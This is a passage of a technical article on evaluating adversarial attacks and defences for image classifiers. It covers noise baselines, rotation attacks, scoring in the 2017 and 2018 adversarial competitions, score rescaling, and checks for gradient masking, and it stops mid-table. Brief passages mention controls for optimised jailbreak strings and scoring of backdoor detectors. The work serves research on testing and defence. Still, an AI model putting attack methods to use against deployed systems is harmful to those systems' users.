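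These tests are weaker evidence for purely random noise, since a hundredth of 150,528 is still about 1,500 directions, and with that many the boundary can be much more curved before the formula fails. Franceschi and colleagues tested random noise directly on 200 ImageNet photographs, looking for the noise level at which 1.5% of draws changed the label given by VGG-19, a deep image classifier from 2014. One constant in their formula does not come from the theory, so they set it using a linear classifier for handwritten digits. With the same value, the formula closely predicted VGG-19's tolerance for noise under every norm they tried. They also used the theory to predict how coarsely one could round an image's colours before the label changed, since rounding errors resemble uniform noise. Most photographs kept their label even at 3 bits, when the damage was obvious to the eye.

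### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The argument also works in reverse. If noise sometimes causes errors, one can estimate how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the formula for a linear classifier. Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per value causes errors on a share $\mu$ of draws around an image. The nearest error is then at the $L_2$ distance

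$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. For $\mu = 0.01$, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is about −2.33.

Their example uses the dimensions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. If a linear classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy images at $\sigma = 0.1$, its nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy image is about $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, away, which is 24 times as far. This gap between noise and attack exists only because images have so many values. With three values per input, a typical noisy image would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

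The formula also shows that an error-free test in noise reveals little about how far away the nearest error is. If someone makes 1,000 draws around an image at $\sigma = 0.1$ and none causes an error, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%, which puts the nearest error at least 0.27 away. With 10,000 error-free draws, that distance rises only to 0.34. Showing that the nearest error is at least 1 away, which is less than a fifth of the length of the noise on CIFAR-10, would require establishing an error rate below $10^{-23}$, which no feasible number of draws could do.

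To see whether the formula holds for neural networks, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. Since PGD can miss closer errors, the measured distances are upper bounds.

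One ImageNet photograph shows how well this works and where its limits are. With noise of 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula put the nearest miniature-poodle error 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. But the prediction applies only to that label. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error only 0.024 away, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

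Part of the link holds without any assumption about the shape of the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier makes errors on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. No other shape keeps errors farther away than a flat boundary does. The theorem concerns the noisy copies, though, so a network could in principle keep errors away from the original image while still failing in noise. Ford and colleagues found this behaviour in the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST, which resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

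Despite this exception, Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences with noise. A defence that moves errors further away should usually reduce errors in noise too, and a tester can measure those without a gradient. The team tried several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to mask gradients, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The MNIST network shows that failing this check does not prove a defence useless, but the check is easy to run and failure is a reason for suspicion.

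### Choosing the noise

A benchmark's noise baseline also depends heavily on the noise distribution. In a linear classifier with independent noise on every value, the typical shift in the output is proportional to the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the individual changes. Random-sign noise uses the full $L_\infty$ budget at every value. Uniform noise, which CleverHans adds, usually changes values by less than the budget allows. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so an organiser has to clip it to the budget. The table gives the results for the image whose margin was 1% of the aligned shift.

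| Noise | RMS change per value | Margin in standard deviations | Chance that one draw changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign | $\varepsilon$ | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Gaussian with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, clipped to $\pm\varepsilon$ | $0.72\varepsilon$ | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Uniform | $0.58\varepsilon$ | 5.4 | 1 in 24 million |

All three stay within the same budget, and a paper could describe any of them as random noise. The CleverHans version is the weakest. The difference is smaller over a whole test set, where some images are very close to the boundary and others are far away, but the order stays the same.

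Salt-and-pepper noise turns a few scattered pixels black or white. It exceeds any small $L_\infty$ budget but fits an $L_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Franceschi and colleagues model it as noise drawn uniformly from such a budget. An optimised attack has an even larger advantage over noise here, because it can put the entire budget on the value with the largest weight. For Gaussian weights the gap is of the order of $\sqrt{2d\ln d}$, or about 1,900 for the 224-pixel image, compared with 310 for the $L_\infty$ budget with the same classifier.

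Image compression can also affect the result. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception network, trained on noisy images, at the most severe level of Gaussian noise in a public benchmark. The network classified 57% of images correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the benchmark's own JPEG files. Compression had altered the noisy images in ways that are hard to see. An organiser who saves a noise baseline's output in a compressed format may therefore be measuring compression as well as noise.

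The distributions so far treat each value independently, or nearly so, and most of their effects cancel out. Patterned noise can do far more damage, because neighbouring values change together and may push the output the same way. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) borrows two kinds of patterned noise from computer graphics, where artists use them to generate natural-looking textures. Perlin noise assigns random slopes to the points of a grid and blends smoothly between them, and the paper passes the result through a sine wave to create bands. Gabor noise adds up many copies of a small striped patch at random positions. Each kind has only four adjustable parameters.

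One experiment compared Gabor and Perlin noise with a random-sign baseline on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16 out of 255. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the photographs without any attack. Adding the same random-sign pattern to every photograph raised the error to 27.0% for the median pattern. The median Gabor pattern raised it to 49.1% and the median Perlin pattern to 57.7%. Perlin noise thus added 35.4 percentage points to the error, compared with 4.7 for random signs, though neither used any information about the network.

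The patterns also differed in how much the error varied from draw to draw. Across 10,000 random-sign patterns, the error ranged only from 26.0% to 27.9%, so any single draw gives nearly the same result. Across 1,000 Perlin patterns, it ranged from 26.4% to 73.2%. A single draw of Perlin noise could therefore be a poor baseline or a very strong one, and its result is hard to interpret without the spread.

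Co and colleagues then counted a photograph as broken if any of the patterns fooled the network. This gives a random attack many tries, which raises its score.

| Error rate, % | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.4 | 25.9 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Random sign, 10,000 tries | 57.1 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 38.7 | 37.5 |
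| Gabor, 1,000 tries | 97.7 | 96.2 | 89.2 | 81.1 | 72.7 |
| Perlin, 1,000 tries | 98.3 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 79.4 |

The random-sign baseline did much worse even though it had ten times as many tries. Adversarial training, which had used gradient-based attacks, helped only slightly. Co and colleagues argue that it did not prepare the network for other kinds of perturbation.

Co and colleagues also compared Perlin noise with the bandits attack, which estimates the target model's gradient by querying it. Perlin patterns with randomly chosen parameters fooled Inception v3 on 91.6% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, within 1,000 queries each. The bandits attack succeeded on 73.6% within the same limit, and overtook Perlin noise only when allowed 10,000 queries, reaching 96.9%. The bandits attack has to search hundreds of thousands of dimensions, while the random attack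 draws from a small family of patterns that happen to work well on this kind of network.

Co and colleagues call an attack non-trivial if it significantly outperforms random signs. By their own results, this is a low bar, because an attack could beat random signs by 20 points and still do worse than a texture drawn from a graphics algorithm. However, two patterns with the same $L_\infty$ budget are not necessarily equally noticeable, and Co and colleagues point out that coarse patterns tend to be more visible than fine ones.

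### Rotations and shifts

The advantage of an optimised attack also depends on how many numbers the attacker can change. If the attacker can only rotate an image and shift it sideways or up and down, there are three numbers to choose instead of 150,528, and random guessing is much more competitive. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image in each direction. They compared a single random choice, the worst of 10 random choices, a grid search over 775 combinations, and a gradient attack that started from a random choice and took 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy of networks with ordinary training.

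| Accuracy, % | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random choice | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack did about as much damage as one random choice, and ten random choices did far more. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the loss, though for pixel changes such a result would usually suggest a mistake in the gradient attack. They plotted the loss for a few images as the rotation and shift varied, and found a bumpy surface with many low peaks, where a gradient attack easily gets stuck. The grid search avoids this by trying every combination on the grid, which is feasible with three parameters but not with thousands.

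Rotating or shifting an image can push part of it out of the frame, so the errors might have come from missing content. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and retraining the networks on the padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

Robustness to pixel changes did not carry over to rotations. Under grid search, an MNIST network adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ changes kept only 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. A random baseline therefore has to draw from the same set of changes that the optimised attack may use, so pixel noise would be the wrong baseline for a rotation attack.

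The same rule gives controls for other attacks. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places over part of a scene. It can cause errors simply by hiding what is behind it, and a random patch of the same size in the same place shows how many. For a jailbreak that appends an optimised string of gibberish, a natural control is a random string of the same length. This control has an advantage over the direct request, because the random string is likely to cause some of the same judging errors as the optimised one, and comparing the two scores removes part of that error.

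## How do baselines anchor a competition score?

A competition score depends on the other entrants as well as on the entry. An attack that succeeds 78% of the time may have faced strong defences or weak ones. A baseline's score in the same contest roughly indicates which, because the baseline's method is public, other people have tested it elsewhere, and it faces the same opponents on the same images as the other entries.

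### Scores and ranks in 2017

The organisers judged the final round of the 2017 competition on 5,000 secret images. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defence on one image, and a defence earned a point for each correct label. Let $D$ be the set of defences, $A$ the set of attacks, $N$ the number of images, $a(I_k)$ the altered version of image $I_k$, and $y_k$ the correct label. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Kurakin and colleagues scored a non-targeted attack as

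$$\text{Score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\big]$$

and a defence as

$$\text{Score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big].$$

A targeted attack earned a point only if the defence gave the chosen label. Every score is an average over opponents and runs from 0 to 1. The set $A$ in the defence formula includes both targeted and non-targeted attacks.

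If a program crashed or ran out of time on any image, the organisers did not use it to score its opponents. Dividing the winners' point totals by their scores shows that 145 attacks and 105 defences remained. A perfect attack would have earned 525,000 points and a perfect defence 725,000.

| Track | Entries | Top score | Best baseline | Its score | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 0.782 | FGSM | 0.346 | 44 |
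| Targeted attack | 65 | 0.402 | Iterative attack, 20 steps | 0.200 | 24 |
| Defence | 107 | 0.953 | Ensemble adversarial training | 0.773 | 56 |

The baseline targeted attack is the basic iterative method, aimed at a chosen label. The baseline defence is an Inception ResNet v2 network trained on adversarial images generated using several other networks. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks.

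Mid-ranked entries were no better than the baselines. The median entrant in the non-targeted track, 46th of 91, did not beat FGSM, a single gradient step that had been public for almost three years. About half of the defences did not beat a network the organisers had supplied, and about two-thirds of the targeted attacks did not beat 20 steps of a standard method. Some of these entries may have been lightly edited sample code, which was the easiest way to enter.

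Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. The five best non-targeted attacks were within 2.6 points of one another on a scale of 100, and the fifth was 41 points ahead of FGSM. Because the attacks were scored on a sample of 5,000 images, a score near 78 has a standard error of up to 0.6 points. The winner led the next two attacks by 0.5 and 0.8 points. Comparisons between attacks are somewhat more precise than the standard error suggests, because every attack was scored on the same images. Even so, a different sample might have changed the order of the top three, though no plausible sample would have put FGSM ahead of them.

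### The baselines below the best one

Kurakin and colleagues' tables list only the best baseline for each track. They drew dashed lines on a plot to mark the scores of the baselines they had provided, but printed no numbers for the no-op and random-noise attacks. The tables show only that neither attack scored above 0.346.

The no-op score equals the average clean error of the 105 defences, and there is some reason to think it was low. The organisers collected new photographs, labelled them with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. If they threw out the photographs that the classifier got wrong, the rest would be easy for similar networks. The defence that best resisted FGSM misclassified only 1.7% of the FGSM images, so it probably made few errors on clean ones too. But a few badly built defences could have raised the average, and without the published no-op score,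 nobody can subtract the clean errors from FGSM's 0.346.

An attack had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, and the organisers treated any missing image as correctly labelled. An attack that crashed before producing any images therefore scored zero, less than the no-op attack, which copied the images unchanged. A careful entrant would have written out the unmodified images first and replaced them with adversarial ones as they became ready.

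### A score depends on the field

A score averaged over opponents depends on who enters. Suppose a defence labels 98% of unmodified images correctly, but only 60% of the images from ten strong attacks. If ten more people enter the no-op attack, the defence's score rises from 60% to 79%, though the defence has not changed. The baseline defence's score would rise too, so a comparison between the two is more stable than either score alone.

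Weak opponents probably raised the scores in 2017. About half the non-targeted attacks did no better than FGSM. Every defence's score also included results against the targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker than the non-targeted ones. The winning attack did less well against a stronger set of defences. The new attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) averaged 73.0% against the top 2017 defences and the official baselines, 6.6 points better than the 2017 winner. The winner must therefore have scored about 66.4% on this set, compared with 78.2% in the competition.

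Weighting opponents differently can also change the ranking. Takuya Akiba's team came fourth in the non-targeted track with a neural network trained to produce adversarial images directly, without computing gradients during the contest. It took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for the winner. Akiba reports in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that his team ranked first when another participant reanalysed the results in the style of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. He thinks this suggests that the attack worked especially well against the best defences. FGSM's score would also change under such a scheme, so baseline scores need to be recalculated for each new weighting.

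The baseline defence had a handicap because attackers knew what it was, while competitors could keep their defences secret. TSAIL's non-targeted attack computed gradients on eight networks at once, including an Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, apparently the same network as the best baseline defence. The attack was therefore close to a white-box attack against that baseline, but had to rely on transfer against a secret defence. Some of the winning defence's 18-point lead over the baseline may reflect secrecy instead of robustness. Entrants who built their defences on the same public network shared the handicap, but the data do not show how large it was.

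The targeted scores depend even more on public networks. TSAIL found that its targeted attacks did not transfer, so it aimed them at commonly used networks. A targeted score of 0.402 may largely reflect how many defenders had built on one of those networks.

The competition had three development rounds before the final, and both attacks and defences improved over that time. Comparing an attack's score in August with its score in October would be misleading, because the defences had changed. Kurakin and colleagues instead plotted the gap between the top entry and the best baseline in each round, and found that it widened. This gap is a better measure of progress but still imperfect, because stronger defences lower the scores of both the FGSM baseline and the leading attack, though not necessarily by the same amount.

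A good entry can become the next contest's baseline. A 2018 successor to the 2017 contest kept nearly the same rules, and *CAAD 2018* (2018) presents the published 2017 solutions, starting with the momentum attack, as work entrants could build on. An entrant who beat only FGSM would have been behind the previous year's solutions.

### Rescaling the score

Benchmarks sometimes combine a score and its baseline into a single number. If $S$ is the score, $B$ the baseline's score and $C$ the ceiling, the highest score possible, the rescaled score is

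$$R = \frac{S-B}{C-B}.$$

It is 0 for an entry that equals the baseline, 1 for a perfect entry, and negative for an entry that does worse than the baseline. Here are the 2017 winners with $C = 1$:

| Track | $S$ | $B$ | Plain difference, points | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 0.782 | 0.346 | 43.5 | 0.67 |
| Targeted attack | 0.402 | 0.200 | 20.2 | 0.25 |
| Defence | 0.953 | 0.773 | 18.0 | 0.79 |

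For the defence, the rescaled score is the share of the baseline's errors that a submission removes. The baseline mislabelled 22.7% of the attacked images and the winner 4.7%, so the winner removed 79% of the baseline's errors. The defence track shows the smallest improvement of the three tracks by plain difference but the largest by rescaled score, because the baseline had left only 22.7 points to gain.

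The choice of baseline has a large effect on $R$. For the top non-targeted attack in the contest, $R$ is 0.78 if $B$ is zero, 0.67 if the baseline is FGSM, and only 0.11 if the baseline is the fifth-placed attack, which scored 0.756. An author who may choose the baseline can therefore largely determine $R$.

The score also depends on the ceiling, $C$. Setting $C = 1$ for attacks assumes that a perfect attacker could fool every defence on every image, even with a budget of 4 steps out of 255. That is probably false, but nobody knows the true ceiling. If it were 0.9, the top non-targeted attack would score 0.79 instead of 0.67.

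Rescaling becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. Let $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard errors of the two scores, and suppose that these errors are small and independent. Then the standard error of the rescaled score is approximately

$$\sigma_R \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + (1-R)^2\,\sigma_B^2}}{C-B}.$$

When the baseline score is close to 1, small differences in accuracy change $R$ a lot because its denominator is small. If a baseline defence scores 0.98 on 5,000 images and a new defence scores 0.985, $R$ is 0.25. If the new defence got just 25 more images right, $R$ would double to 0.5. With the 2017 baseline of 0.773, the same 25 images would change $R$ by only 0.02. Testing both defences on the same images usually reduces the error, since some of the random variation cancels, but the denominator is still small.

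A rescaled score also does not show how much risk remains. A defence that raises robust accuracy from 20% to 36% has an $R$ of 0.2, and so does one that raises it from 95% to 96%, but the first still fails on 64 of every 100 attacked images and the second on 4. A plain difference would separate these cases, at 16 points and 1 point, but like MLCommons' Resilience Gap, it has to appear with the two scores it is calculated from.

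Within one track, rescaling never changes the ranking, because it applies the same subtraction and division to every score. It can change the ranking when a benchmark averages several tasks with different baselines, which is also where it is most useful.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it tests efficiency rather than robustness. It gave AI agents millions of unlabelled items and a budget far too small to send each one to a large language model. An agent could train a small model or write a program to label them. The three tasks were extracting attributes such as a product's material from a shop listing, sorting search results into four grades of relevance, and detecting text written by a language model. If an agent left items unlabelled, the benchmark filled them in with an uninformative answer, which was an empty string for the first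 task, a random grade for the second and a confidence of 0.5 for the third.

For each task, Sonthalia and colleagues set $B$ to the score of these fallback answers and $C$ to the score of the correct labels, then averaged the three rescaled scores. The first two tasks use versions of F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The third uses AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher confidence than a randomly chosen human-written one, with ties counting as half. The paper's aggregate scores imply that the fallback answers score about 0, 0.198 and 0.5 on the three tasks, in that order.

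| | Attributes | Relevance | Detection | Plain average | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback answers only | 0 | 0.198 | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.500 | 0.294 | 0.061 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 0.405 | 0.265 | 0.730 | 0.467 | 0.316 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.429 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.278 |

GLM 5.3 has a higher plain average than GPT 5.6 Terra, but that average includes GLM's full 0.516 on detection, where giving every text the same answer scores 0.5. Rescaling counts only the part above 0.5 and puts Terra ahead. It also shows that GPT 5.6 Sol achieved almost nothing, since it scored the same as the fallback answers on two of the three tasks.

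The paper also reports a ratio that doesn't subtract the score from random guessing. On search relevance, agents running on Claude Opus 5 scored 0.499, while the same model scored 0.609 when it judged a sample of items one at a time. Sonthalia and colleagues say that the agents retained about 82% of the model's performance at roughly 1/657 of the cost. By this measure, random grades would retain 33%. The agents kept 73% of the model's advantage over random guessing. On the scale used for the benchmark's aggregate score, which runs from random guessing to perfect labels, they scored 38%. The saving is still impressive, but the 82% figure understates the loss of quality.

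### Floors that need no experiment

A detector that gives every text the same confidence has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every comparison is a tie and each tie counts as half. This floor is known without running the detector and has no sampling error.

Probability forecasts have a similar floor. In TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors in neural networks, a detector examines a trained network and gives the probability $p$ that someone has planted a hidden trigger in it. Cross-entropy is a standard way to score such answers. With $y = 1$ for a network that has a backdoor and $y = 0$ for a clean one, the penalty is

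$$-\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

averaged over all the networks. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 pays $-\ln 0.5$, or $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, on every network, whatever the truth.

The rescaling formula still applies here. The ceiling $C$ is now zero, the perfect score, so $R$ becomes $1 - S/\ln 2$. A detector with a cross-entropy of 0.35 has an $R$ of about 0.5, because its cross-entropy is about half that of a detector that always predicts a probability of 0.5.

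A detector can be informative and still have a cross-entropy above 0.693, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a detector picks the right answer for 90% of networks but always assigns its answer a probability of 99.9%. Each mistake then adds 6.9 to its total, and its average is 0.692, almost exactly what it would get by answering 0.5 every time. If it assigned 90% instead, its average would be 0.325. An organiser who publishes only the cross-entropy would make a useful but overconfident detector look no better than guessing.

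The floor of 0.693 is also demanding only if about half the networks have backdoors. If 20% do, and entrants know it, a detector can answer 0.2 for every network and average 0.500. That is 28% better than always answering 0.5, and the detector hasn't examined any networks. The right trivial baseline is therefore the best constant answer, which depends on the share of networks with backdoors.

### Scoring by distance in 2018

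The next competition at the same conference measured how large a change an attack needed, instead of how often it succeeded within a fixed budget. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), the organisers' final report, describes classifiers that sorted photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into 200 classes. An attack could query the target model up to 1,000 times per image and received only the predicted label each time. It then had to return a misclassified image as close as possible to the original in $L_2$ distance.

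For a model $m$, the organisers took the smallest change found by any of the five best attacks, $A_5$, on each image $s$, and then the median over the images:

$$\text{Score}(m) = \underset{s}{\text{median}}\ \min_{a \in A_5}\ \|\hat{s}_a - s\|_2,$$

where $\hat{s}_a$ is the adversarial image that attack $a$ found. A higher score is better for a model. An attack's score was its median distance over all images and the five best models, and there a lower score is better.

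Taking the minimum makes this score much less sensitive to weak entries than the 2017 average. Adding ten weak attacks to the pool could not raise any model's score, because the organisers counted only the attack that came closest on each image. A baseline attack therefore affects a model's score only on images where the baseline did better than every other attack.

The organisers provided five untargeted attacks:

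- adding Gaussian noise
- adding salt-and-pepper noise
- the Boundary Attack, a random walk along the border between two labels, with fewer steps than usual
- one gradient step on a substitute network, relying on transfer
- the basic iterative method on the same substitute

They also provided three models: an ordinary ResNet-18 image classifier, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a ResNet-18 with fixed noise inside the network. The targeted track had three attacks. The simplest blended the original photograph with one from the target class until the label changed.

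The two noise attacks play a different role under a distance score than they did in 2017. With no fixed budget, an attacker can increase the noise until the label changes, then compare the size of that change with the distance any other attack needs. These images have 12,288 colour values, so on a linear classifier Gaussian noise would need to be roughly $\sqrt{12{,}288}$, or 111, times as large as the best possible change. A noise baseline should therefore score very poorly, and an attack with a similar score would have something wrong with it.

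The baselines also solved a circular problem. Scoring a model requires the five best attacks, which can't be identified without the five best models. In the contest proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) planned to use the baselines as everyone's first opponents and then replace them with the leading entries. The organisers did use the five baseline attacks in the opening round. For the final evaluation, they started again with all the entries and 10 images, dropped the worse half, and repeated this with more images until ten models and ten attacks remained. They then ran those against each other in full to find the top five.

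### When the attack fails, and when it has nothing to do

When an attack fails to find a misclassified image, the failure counts as the distance between the original and a uniform grey image, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*. Leaving failures out would reward an attack for failing on hard images, since its median would cover only the easy ones. A grey image keeps nothing of the photograph, so this distance is about as bad as a result can be, but it is finite and easy to compute for every image.

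This penalty can be estimated from an image's distance to grey. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the image's values typically differ from grey by 0.25, that distance is $0.25 \times 111$, or about 28. The five best scores on AIcrowd's leaderboard range from 1.600 to 2.293. If they use the same scale, the best score, 1.600, corresponds to a typical change of 3.7 steps out of 255 per colour value. The leaderboard lists no baseline beside these scores, so readers can't tell from it how impressive 1.600 was.

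Because the score is a median, the exact penalty hardly matters for an attack that usually succeeds. If the attack fails on 20% of cases, those penalties go to the far end of the list, and the median becomes a slightly larger distance among the successes. Once more than half the cases are failures, the median is a distance to grey, and the distances the attack achieved in its successes no longer affect the score.

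An image that the model misclassifies before any attack is the opposite case. AIcrowd's rules for the model track assign it a distance of zero, because the score measures the smallest change that makes the model fail, and here no change is needed. In effect, every model is tested against a no-op attack in addition to the five real ones.

This rule makes clean errors expensive. If a model has a clean error of $e$, its list of distances begins with a share $e$ of zeros. For $e$ below one half, the median of the whole list is the distance at the

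$$\frac{0.5-e}{1-e}$$

quantile of the images that the model first got right. With a clean error of 10%, the score is the 44th percentile of those distances. With 30%, it is the 29th percentile, so the images on which the model is least robust decide the result. With 50% or more, the score is zero however robust the model is on the rest. A model that gives every photograph the same label therefore scores zero.

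The no-op attack does far worse in this attack track than it did in 2017. It succeeds at distance zero on the images the models already misclassify and fails on all the others. If the models classify most images correctly, its median distance is the distance to a grey image, which is the same score an attack that always crashes would get.

### Did the winners beat the baselines?

Brendel and colleagues tested the three winning defences and two of the baseline models, the ordinary ResNet-18 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, against several sets of attacks. These included the five baseline attacks from the opening round and the five winning attacks from the final. If attackers and defenders improve equally, the typical distance in the final may be the same as at the start. Running old attacks on new models, and new attacks on old models, shows how much each side improved.

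The results are charted without printed values, so the winners can be compared with the baselines only qualitatively. Fooling the winning defences took substantially larger changes to the input than fooling the baseline models, and the winning attacks found much smaller changes than the baseline attacks did. With 1,000 queries and no access to the model's internals, the winning attacks came much closer than the baselines to the performance of white-box gradient attacks. Brendel and colleagues conclude that the winners "vastly outperformed" the baselines, some of which had been state of the art before the contest.

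The organisers limit this claim to the contest's own threat model, and their white-box test supports that caution. When they ran four gradient-based attacks with full access to each model, the winning defences kept only a small part of their advantage over the baselines. The organisers could see this because they had a fixed reference model. If they had compared the winners only with one another, the large improvement against black-box attacks would have looked like a general one.

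As in 2017, the baselines were at a disadvantage because attackers had access to the models. The second-place team in the untargeted attack track started each attack from an adversarial image made on the organisers' ResNet-50, and the second-place team in the targeted track used gradients from both the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50. These attacks could therefore use a baseline's own gradients against it, but the winning defences kept their parameters secret during the contest. The black-box results may therefore exaggerate how much more robust the winning defences were than the baselines.

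Distances do not fit the rescaling formula well, since they have no obvious ceiling except the distance to grey, but they do allow ratios. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind the winning defence and reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean distance. The contest ranked models by median distance, however, and a few images that are very hard to attack can raise the mean without affecting the median. The figure also compares the defence with another strong entry, so it shows only how close the top two entries were. A ratio to the undefended ResNet-18 would have shown how much protection the defence gave.

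## How do trivial attacks reveal a broken evaluation?

A bug in an attack usually makes the defence look stronger, and the final score gives no hint of it. Evaluators can catch many such bugs by running several simple attacks on the same system and comparing their success rates, which should come out in this order:

$$\text{no-op} \le \text{random noise} \le \text{one gradient step} \le \text{many gradient steps}.$$

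Each attacker in this list has all the options of the one before. An attacker who may add noise can choose to add none, and an attacker who can compute a gradient can ignore it. The best possible attack of each kind should therefore succeed at least as often as the best of the kind before. Real attacks fall short of the best possible, so a result that breaks this order doesn't always mean there is a bug, but it does mean that the attack that scored too low can be improved.

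The success rate should also never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows. With an unlimited budget it should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the photograph with a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues point out that an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 1, already lets an attacker turn any image into the same plain grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common labels its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

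| Violation | Most likely cause | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The no-op success rate differs from the known clean error | Faulty image loading or shifted labels | A different set of test images |
| An attack does worse than the no-op | The attack uses the wrong label or steps the wrong way | The attack repairs some errors, or the model has learned to recognise it |
| Random search finds errors that a gradient attack misses | Gradient masking | The attacker has only a few numbers to choose, as with rotations |
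| One gradient step beats many | Gradient masking, or badly chosen steps | The attack has to transfer to another network |
| Success falls as the budget grows | A mistake in the step size or clipping | A single step overshoots |
| Every attack scores the same as the no-op | A scoring bug, such as grading the original images | A classifier that always gives the same label |
| An unlimited attack stays below 100% | The attack gets stuck | A classifier that always gives the same label |

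Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image as well as on average. A gradient attack can have a higher average success rate than random search and still fail on some images where random search succeeds, and those images are the ones to investigate.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including CleverHans, returned the image from the last step even if an earlier step had fooled the classifier. This bug means that extra steps can lower an attack's success rate. Bad settings are another common reason that attacks fail. One defence that combined several networks had 48% robust accuracy in its original evaluation, which used 10 steps of PGD, but 0% when the attack used 100 steps.

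### A classifier that rounds its output

A very small classifier is enough to show how gradient masking upsets the order. Suppose an image has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the classifier computes its confidence that the image shows a cat as

$$p = 0.5 + x_1 - x_2.$$

The classifier answers "cat" if $p$ is above 0.5. The image (0.55, 0.50) shows a cat, and the classifier gets it right with $p = 0.55$. The attacker may change each of the image's values by up to 0.1.

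If the loss is $1-p$, its gradient is $(-1, +1)$, so FGSM lowers the first value and raises the second, each by the full 0.1. The new image is (0.45, 0.60), $p$ falls to 0.35, and the classifier gets it wrong.

Now suppose a defender rounds $p$ to 0 or 1 before the classifier outputs it. The output for the original image is 1, and it remains 1 if either value changes slightly. The loss is therefore flat around the image, so its gradient there is zero. FGSM adds $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, and returns the original image. PGD also returns the original image if it starts there. If it starts from a random point, it never leaves that point, so it is equivalent to a random-noise attack with a single draw.

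The rounding hasn't changed any of the classifier's answers, so the image (0.45, 0.60) still fools it. Random search can find such images without a gradient. If the attacker draws both changes uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the attack succeeds when the second change exceeds the first by more than 0.05, which happens in 28% of draws.

| Attack | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
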